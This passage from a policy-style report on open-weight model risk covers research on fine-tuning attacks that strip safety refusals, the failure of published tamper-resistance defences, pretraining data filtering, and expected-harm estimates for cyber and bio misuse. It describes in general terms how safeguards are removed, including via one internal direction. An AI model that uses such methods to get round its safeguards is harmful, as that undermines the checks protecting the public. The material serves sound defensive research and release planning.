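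For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results would have been misleading. When the researchers looked only for the highest harm score, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, which would make it a poor assistant for any purpose, including a harmful one.

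All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of tampering produced the highest harm score for 14 of the models, so a tester who used only that kind would have underestimated the worst-case harm from the other seven.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. TAR reduced the worst case most, by 0.12, but the model defended with it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, some defences worked after careful tuning. The best result came from Booster, which cut Qwen3-8B's harm score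 from 0.56 to 0.07.

These results show that refusals are easy to remove, but not that the models are dangerous afterwards. StrongREJECT gives high scores to specific, convincing answers, and a small model can produce such answers even when they are wrong. The 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. In preliminary tests, however, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight relative, so its larger size did not protect it.

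### Filtering the training data

All of those defences are meant to change what a trained model does with its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, instead tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text about dual-use biology removed.

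Their filter has two stages. First, software searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers built from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text, then filters the rest. Running the classifier took under 1% of the computing used for training. Their strongest filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

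The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that did not show the options together. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

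They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the biology text the filter was meant to exclude, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted learning it throughout, while the best defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring out the knowledge either, which is good evidence that they had never learned it.

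The protection from filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful topics scramble its internal activity, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

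O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where an assistant that can read fifty papers and combine them might help a great deal. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, so a model ignorant of a field may also search badly, but they know of no test of this in large models.

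Filtering also seems to work better for removing a whole field of science than for removing toxic language or teaching a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from almost any text. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because the knowledge attackers need overlaps closely with what defenders need. Model M's developer could filter out texts on breaking into systems, but nobody has shown that this would make the model safer while keeping it good at finding and fixing flaws.

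### Evidence from other filtered models

Wallace and colleagues found that halving several of gpt-oss's biological datasets had no noticeable effect. This is compatible with the results in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. A fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty after halving, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, depending on how developers do it. They add that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed, so outsiders can't tell which kind of filtering the developer used.

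More precise filters may do better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related subjects such as biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

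The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and no worse on other subjects. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, so not knowing a subject didn't stop it from learning to decline questions about it.

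Their fine-tuning results are less encouraging. Retraining the largest model took 13 times as many tokens after token blanking as after an unlearning method. Document filtering, the approach closest to that of O'Brien and colleagues, had an advantage of only 1.5 times, compared with more than ten in the earlier study. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so neither study's figure is a reliable guide to a model like gpt-oss. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, whichever defence they had.

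Filtering training data for safety may also reduce a model's general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filtering for quality rather than safety and found that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered data worked best. Sufficiently large models extracted useful information even from very noisy text. A safety filter removes a much more specific part of the data, but if a developer is running short of text, losing 8% of it may weaken its model in ways that tests on a 6.9-billion-weight model would not reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still cites the 6.9-billion-weight models as evidence for filtering, though they are far smaller than the models whose release worries people.

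### Why strong results did not last

Researchers who invent a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other people test the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), for example, introduced TAR and called it the first method to prove robust under the paper's rigorous testing. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. Its developers reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

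Qi and colleagues tested the published TAR model and a model protected by RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the defences were claimed to resist. Guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice biology test they used for TAR.

| What Qi and colleagues changed | What the developers had reported | What Qi and colleagues found |
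|---|---|---|
| TAR: the order of the training data, in five runs | About 25% after two of the attacks, 45% after a third | Over 60% in the best run of each attack, close to the undefended model |
| RepNoise: the order of the training data, in five runs | Over 90% of harmful questions refused after training on 10,000 examples | At two of three settings, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
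| TAR, first version: the format of the question, with no tampering | About 25% | Over 45% |
| TAR: training on material it was not meant to forget | Knowledge removed | Most of the knowledge recovered |

The first two rows concern random variation between runs. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, developers who run it once have an 80% chance of seeing their defence hold. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of breaking the defence at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The developers had fixed the order of the training data, so they got the same result every time and could not see how much the results would otherwise vary.

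The attacks also became more reliable when run with a widely used fine-tuning program instead of the developers' own. Small changes to ordinary training settings helped the attacks too. Qi and colleagues traced this to TAR's protection, much of which seemed to come from making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. A careful attacker can avoid that instability.

Averages also hid failures. The TAR paper reported the mean result over 28 attacks, most of them variations on one method, although an attacker would use whichever attack worked. In the developers' own tests, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute had largely broken the defence, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely changed the average.

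The last row of the table shows the most serious result. If a model had lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on something else could not bring that knowledge back, so Qi and colleagues conclude that the defence had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* passed this test, which is a better reason to trust filtering than their resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

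### How to test durability

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers repeat each attack with different random seeds (the numbers that determine chance choices such as the order of the data) and report the worst result. They also recommend using both established attack software and attacks designed for the particular defence. Developers should check for side effects too, since one version of TAR became overly cautious about harmless biology. Before claiming that a model has forgotten something, they should test it with rephrased questions and after retraining it on unrelated data.

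They also want developers to say exactly what a defence protects against, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, and buyers can plan accordingly. A developer could similarly state that a model's refusals withstood each of five named methods for a given number of tokens, with 20 runs per method.

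Suppose Model M's developer follows this advice and measures how many steps it takes to remove the model's refusals. (The figures are illustrative.) Across 20 runs with each of five methods, removal typically takes 300 steps, but the fastest run takes 40, so the developer records 40. The developer leaves the release plan unchanged because the score of 47 that put Model M in the yellow zone came from a version without refusals.

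### Losing safeguards by accident

Many people who weaken a model's safeguards will do so by accident. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless data raised harm scores while barely affecting general ability. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after such training, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore give customers a less safe assistant without noticing, especially if it checks only whether the model has improved at banking.

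Defences meant to be durable can also fail when a model is trained on harmless data. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely recovered its willingness to answer harmful questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after training on encyclopedia text. An attacker could use harmless data on purpose and would not need specialised material.

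Accidental loss is nevertheless the easier problem. An ordinary company isn't searching for the settings that do the most damage, so a defence that resists only weak attacks could still help it. Qi and colleagues consider this progress, as long as developers don't present it as protection against determined attackers. The company can also rerun the original refusal tests after fine-tuning, which developers could encourage by publishing the tests with the weights.

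### The price to an attacker

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 to $3 per processor-hour, it would cost about $70 to $100. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same training would cost under $2,000 for a model as large as gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues suggest that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The criminal group in Model M's plan has $100,000, so it could afford the computing under either estimate.

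O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think the real barrier may be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that collecting suitable material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used.

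This argument applies only to filtered models. Training on a hundred harmless examples can remove a model's refusals, so the need for data does not protect them. Even for filtered models, the $200,000 probably overstates the cost, because it included writing test questions that an attacker would not need. Later attackers may not have to pay it, since they can download the altered model.

The barrier is probably highest for novices working alone, who would struggle to tell which documents matter. Someone who can choose them well already has much of the expertise that the filter was meant to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort of assembling such data relates to the ability a model gains from it. Until then, thorough filtering gives developers reason to expect a lower worst-case score, but they still have to fine-tune the filtered model to measure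 that score.

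## Estimating how likely and how severe harm would be

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate three quantities that Model M's worst-case score of 47 doesn't measure: how many people would use the model to attack someone, how often they would succeed, and how much each success would harm the victims. They combine these estimates into an expected amount of harm.

### From a list of hazards to a probability

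Analysts begin by listing hazards, the possible sources of harm, but they tend to list the ones that everyone already discusses. To prevent this, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes assessors through four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. If Model M is bad at maintaining a long plan, as GLM-5.2 may have been, its developer should consider what would happen if somebody built a tool that did the planning for it.

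Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to look for harm from a model's incompetence as well as from its skill. A gang might use Model M to help steal data, but an assistant that a clinic built on Model M might delete patient records by mistake.

Analysts then trace the path from each hazard to the harm. They can build an event tree, which starts from an event, such as the release of Model M, and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Or they can build a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend using the fault tree to find the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the harm, because those should be estimated first.

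Model M's developer estimates the chance of each step in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a company's files and demand payment. The figures here are illustrative. The criminals can get in through a deceptive email, which works 12% of the time, or an unpatched software flaw, which works 9% of the time. If they try both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.12 + 0.09 − (0.12 × 0.09), or about 20%. Once inside, they take over an administrator's account in 40% of cases. From there they reach the important machines half the time, and half of those attacks do enough damage to count as a success. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2%.

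Each probability must be conditional on the earlier links having succeeded. Criminals who can take over an administrator's account are probably better than average at the next link too, so multiplying average success rates would underestimate the likelihood of the whole attack.

Model M could raise the total probability from 2% to 3% by raising the chance of getting in from 20% to 30%. Raising the probability of each of the four links by a tenth of its value would have almost the same effect, since 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. Mistakes compound in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each link by a quarter gets a total about 2.4 times the correct figure.

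Assessors also estimate how severe the harm would be and how uncertain the whole estimate is. Where there is little historical data, Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as a factor of ten, to exact figures. Their scheme, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, has nine levels of likelihood and six of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combines them to place each scenario in one of ten risk categories. To find the likelihood, assessors multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. A developer can influence the first by filtering the training data and the second by limiting access, but it can do neither after publishing the weights.

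Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions at each stage, and the workbook combines their estimates into a report card. The framework favours breadth over depth because Wisakanto and colleagues consider a mediocre answer to the right question more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That suits a general-purpose model that many people will use for many purposes. For a developer with one specific worry, such as Model M's, a detailed model of a few attacks is more useful.

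### Turning benchmark scores into expected losses

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reported that no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked a score to a concrete threat, such as whether a model could run a ransomware attack by itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to supply that link in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The work came from SaferAI, the non-profit that later tested GLM-5.2.

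They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The expected yearly loss from each is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimated these quantities for a world in which AI gave attackers no significant help, using police statistics, security companies' reports and case studies.

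Experts then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities. A model's capability was measured by the hardest task it could solve. For a step that involved exploiting software, for example, an expert would see a BountyBench task and estimate the chance that criminals would succeed at that step with an AI that could solve the task.

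Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing those of others. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required estimates of ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to produce 50 sets per round.

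The researchers arranged the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark result sits at the top and affects the steps below it. Each step also depends on the one before, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B),

where sᵢ means that step i succeeds and B is the benchmark result. The vertical bar means "given".

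Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The software picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, records the loss, then repeats this many times. The spread of recorded losses shows how uncertain the experts are. Using one expert for each draw preserves the links between that expert's estimates. Suppose one adviser to Model M's developer expects 110 attacks a year with a 2.2% success rate, and another expects 150 with a 6% success rate. At $20 million per success, their expected annual losses are $48 million and $180 million, which average $114 million. If the software could combine one adviser's attack count with the other's success rate, both extremes would become rarer and the average would fall to $107 million.

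The Delphi study took so much work that the researchers did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, and a human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. On the small-company ransomware scenario, where they had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected far larger increases in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

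In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. The biggest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can already write personalised emails and research the targets. The estimated losses were higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Newer models now surpass the AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench. For example, the open GLM-5.2 has matched a closed model from February 2026 at hacking.

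In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts judged that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI. The researchers described each quantity with a probability distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. A quantity with a low of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a high of 15 has a mean of 4. If those values change to 2, 3 and 4, the mean falls to 3 even though the most likely value has risen, because the range no longer has a long upper tail. A developer that looked only at the totals might therefore conclude that its model reduced the risk from espionage, even if the fall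 came from the narrower ranges.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrations of the method and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by running a modified open model. This assumption suits open-weight models particularly well.

### Model M's expected harm

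Their baseline, a world without useful AI, suits a release decision less well, because Model M's developer needs to know what its release would add to a world that already has Model B. The developer's baseline therefore includes attacks by people using Model B. For this baseline, its advisers estimate 100 attacks a year on small and medium-sized organisations, a 2% success rate, and an average loss of $20 million per successful attack. They then estimate what would happen if attackers also had a version of Model M that solved 47 of the 100 exercises. All the figures are illustrative.

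| Case | Attacks a year | Success rate | Expected loss a year | Added by Model M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Model M | 100 | 2% | $40 million | none |
| With Model M, low estimate | 120 | 2.2% | $53 million | $13 million |
| With Model M, best guess | 120 | 3% | $72 million | $32 million |
| With Model M, high estimate | 120 | 6% | $144 million | $104 million |

The best guess is that Model M raises the number of attacks by a factor of 1.2 and their success rate by a factor of 1.5, so the expected loss rises by a factor of 1.8. Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to split such an increase between its causes. Here ln 1.5 / ln 1.8 is 0.69, so about 69% of the increase comes from the higher success rate. The developer should therefore spend more effort checking the estimate for the success rate than the one for the number of attacks.

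The high estimate is much further from the best guess than the low one, which raises the expected harm. If the developer treats 2.2% and 6% as the outer limits and applies the formula for the mean, it gets a success rate of (2.2 + 4 × 3 + 6)/6, or about 3.4%. The added harm is then about $41 million a year, over a quarter more than under the best guess.

The average loss of $20 million could also be misleading. The average would be the same if 95 of every 100 successful attacks cost $1 million and the other five cost $381 million. With 3.6 successes a year, the total would then be only a few million dollars in about five years out of six, and hundreds of millions in the others. A developer monitoring harm after release could easily see several years of small losses and conclude that its estimate had been too high.

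The developer cannot end the risk by withdrawing the model, so the estimate has to cover every year people use the weights. If the added harm stays at $32 million a year for five years, the total is $160 million. If it halves each year because defenders improve and attackers move to newer models, the total approaches $64 million. If it grows by 25% a year because people build better tools around Model M, the five-year total is about $263 million. For a closed model that its developer withdrew after three months, the same annual rate would give $8 million. All four cases start from the same yearly estimate, so a developer that compared open and closed releases by yearly harm would miss most of the difference between them.

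A newer open model doesn't necessarily reduce the total harm from releasing Model M. If attackers switch to a better model, Model M does less direct harm, but Model M's release may have helped the newer model's developers or prompted them to publish. The estimate should at least state how long Model M is likely to be the best free option for attackers.

Total cybercrime losses provide a rough check. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Model M's $32 million would be about 0.15% of that, which is possible for one model among many. The institute also surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. Their median forecast for reported losses in 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference reflects progress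 in both open and closed AI, so it doesn't measure how much publishing weights adds to losses.

### Biological risk and closed weights

Biological attacks are much rarer than hacking, so estimates of them depend even more on judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that a lone terrorist or a group of up to five would cause an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. The calculation has six parameters: how many people there are of each type, what share of them could make a virus, how many would get past the practical obstacles, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

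Righetti estimated the chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year without further help from AI. The second estimate assumed an AI that helped with planning and added 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus. With no new safeguards, the chance rose to 1.0% a year and expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to about 10%.

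These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the estimate with the AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the best guess without the AI. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try. US public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was over ten a year.

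Righetti did not distinguish open weights from closed ones. But the assumption of no new safeguards is closer to the situation after an open release, when the developer can't add safeguards to the copies people hold. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came nearer to estimating the effect of keeping weights private. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

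The researchers then asked about two sets of measures. One required the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks. The other required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell to 0.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, so the experts thought the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Because this estimate is for all the measures combined, it cannot be used to work out how much of the reduction would disappear if developers published the weights but DNA companies still screened their orders.

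### How accurate the forecasts have been

A few years of experience is not enough to check an estimated yearly risk of 0.3%. Researchers can check some of the forecasts used in such an estimate, but those forecasts have done poorly so far.

The experts in the 2025 study underestimated how fast AI would improve at biology tests. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched one by April 2025, before the study came out.

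A second group of forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people in a laboratory. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use AI models, some without their biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

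| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did best, and the virologists did worst. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but almost everyone expected AI to help and the trial found no significant effect. Models have improved much since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In mid-2025, though, an AI that had matched leading virologists on a written test did not noticeably improve novices' performance in a laboratory. A developer that converts test scores directly into probabilities of harm could make the same mistake as these forecasters.

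Experts in the 2025 study said that the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues surveyed their own group, yet the median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's figure without the advance. The two groups were made up of different people, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the gap suggests that people's forecasts about a hypothetical capability can be very different from their forecasts once it exists.

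Murray and colleagues have had no equivalent check and compared their nine human experts only with one another. They measured whether the experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as careful experts should. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some did and others hardly did. One expert's estimate of a value with AI was a third of the researchers' figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

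### Objections and replies

Critics say there is too little data to justify numerical risk estimates. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. Cybercrime is far more common than biological attacks, but Murray and colleagues found that data on it is also poor, because attackers publish little, victims hide breaches, and most reports cover successful attacks. To estimate a success rate, analysts also need to know how many attacks failed.

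Supporters reply that developers already judge likelihood whenever they release a model, and that writing down numbers lets others see that judgement. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement where it lacks data. These are good reasons to make the estimates, but they don't make them accurate. Model M has no equivalent of a reactor's operating records, so nearly every number is a judgement, including the baseline of 100 attacks a year.

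Using more experts doesn't help much if they make the same mistake. In the Active Site survey, a large majority of forecasters were wrong in the same direction, so averaging their answers gave a confident wrong answer. Discussion can make this worse. The range of the forecasters' risk estimates narrowed considerably after they saw the trial result and one another's predictions. That agreement may have been justified, because the trial result was new evidence. In a Delphi study without such evidence, experts might agree only because they had heard the same arguments. The problem is greater with simulated experts. SaferAI's five were all the same AI model with different instructions, and they disagreed less than the human experts did.

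One remedy is to collect estimates from people with different kinds of knowledge, such as security staff, insurers, police and experienced forecasters, and to publish each person's numbers as well as the average. Because expertise in a subject is not enough, as the virologists' poor result shows, analysts can also test experts on questions whose answers will soon be known and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

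False precision is a danger even when everyone involved understands the uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give too much weight to numbers because they look exact. The $32 million estimate could end up on a slide for the developer's executives without its range of $13 million to $104 million. Even that range is too narrow, because it varies only the success rate and treats the 120 attacks and the $20 million as known. Wisakanto and colleagues' bands make this mistake harder, but a band that covers a factor of ten may put Model M and Model B in the same category, which doesn't help when a decision depends on the difference between them. Murray and colleagues argue instead for exact numbers, which let experts find precisely where they disagree. Model M's developer can use exact numbers while working on the estimate and report only the range.

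Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a phishing attacker uses the first 100 failures to design the next attempt. Treating attempts as independent therefore underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds. Analysts can partly allow for this by estimating the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, rather than a single email, but they cannot easily allow for attackers who notice that Model M makes some new crime profitable.

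New crimes would also be missing from the list of hazards, and any hazard left off the list counts as zero risk. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only economic damage, and Righetti calls the result for lone terrorists a lower bound on the total biological risk. The sum for Model M therefore estimates the harm from only one path. Its low end doesn't limit the harm the model could do in ways the developer didn't list.

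### What other industries do with such estimates

Touzet and colleagues looked at how five industries use risk estimates. All five combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a design or institution must meet regardless of the probabilities.

| Industry | Fixed requirements | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A reactor must withstand chosen accidents under pessimistic assumptions | How often the core would be damaged, and the consequences |
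| Aviation | An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, with little account of how likely an attack is | Simulations of yearly losses in dollars |
| Finance | Banks must withstand set scenarios, such as a severe recession | The chance of losses above a chosen amount |
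| Submarines | The US Navy requires verifiable evidence that a hull will stay watertight | Mainly new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The nuclear industry's experience is the best argument for PRA. The first large reactor study to use it appeared in 1975. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that was hard to predict with deterministic analysis but well suited to modeling with PRA. This is evidence that PRA can find paths to harm that analysts would otherwise miss, but much weaker evidence that its probabilities were right.

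The US Navy's submarine programme takes the strictest view and does not certify submarines using probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. An AI developer that took the same view would ignore the calculation for Model M and rely on the tests. But a low score on a hacking test is much weaker evidence of safety than the navy's measurements of hull strength. Touzet and colleagues accept that firm guarantees are hard to give because current AI models are opaque, and want more research on systems that engineers can prove safe.

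Developers can borrow a measure from finance to estimate rare, severe harms. Banks commonly report value at risk, the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. That figure doesn't show how large losses are on the other 5%, so they also calculate the average loss on those days. Model M's developer could likewise report the average loss in the worst 5% of simulated years along with the expected loss. If a few attacks cost $381 million each, the average for the worst years would be much higher than the expected loss.

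Open-weight developers have so far published much more fixed safety testing than probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measuring what models could do. OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified releasing gpt-oss and Inkling, respectively, by comparing capabilities, and did not estimate the number of attacks or the resulting damage. The closest published examples to a full PRA for AI misuse come from outsiders such as SaferAI and Righetti, and they cover general levels of capability rather than a particular release.

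A developer knows more than these outsiders about its own model, including the results of fine-tuning it without safeguards, but not about how many criminals or terrorists would use it. It also has a commercial reason to choose low numbers. If it published each estimate with its reasons, outside experts could replace any estimate they disagreed with and see how much the total changed. Righetti's online version of the six-parameter risk model lets readers do this.

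## Designing a staged release

The estimate of Model M's expected harm depends on guesses about how many people would attack with it and how often they would succeed. A developer that widens access in stages can replace some of those guesses with observations while it can still change its plans. Model M scored 47, which is in the yellow zone, where the plan allows only restricted access. Its developer therefore has to decide whom to admit first, what it expects to learn from them and what would make it stop.

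### From internal use to open weights

The first users are the developer's own staff. They find ordinary faults, such as tools that break partway through a task, and the developer can see everything they do. Employees rarely try to use the model for crime, so the developer learns little about misuse. The main new risk is theft, because every extra machine that holds the weights is another place an intruder could steal them from.

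Vetted testers come next, and Thinking Machines would give them different kinds of access depending on their work. Defenders can look for flaws in their own systems just by sending the model requests, as a small group of trusted organisations did when Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Safety researchers need white-box access, which lets them examine the weights and the model's internal activity. Research of this kind on open models found that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that changing a single direction in the model's internal activity can remove refusals. The developer can cut off a tester it no longer trusts, but it can't take back what that person has already learned.

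The developer then opens the model to a limited number of customers through an API, and later to everyone. The developer keeps its filters and logs in place, and can ban accounts or withdraw the model. Customers can still get past the filters with jailbreaks or train their own models on the model's answers, and banning them later does not undo what they have already done.

Limited access reveals common uses but usually misses rare ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Model M's customers tries to break into other people's computers and that monitoring catches half of them. With 500 customers, the developer has only a 2.5% chance of catching anyone. By the 3/n shortcut also used for refusal tests, it would need about 60,000 customers for a 95% chance. A trial with a few hundred customers that detects no misuse is therefore almost no evidence that criminals won't use the model.

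With hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, Tinker, argues that this approach keeps most of the benefits of openness. The developer can monitor how customers change the model and can revoke access. But customers can train away refusals or add skills, so the worst-case harm is greater than if they could only send requests.

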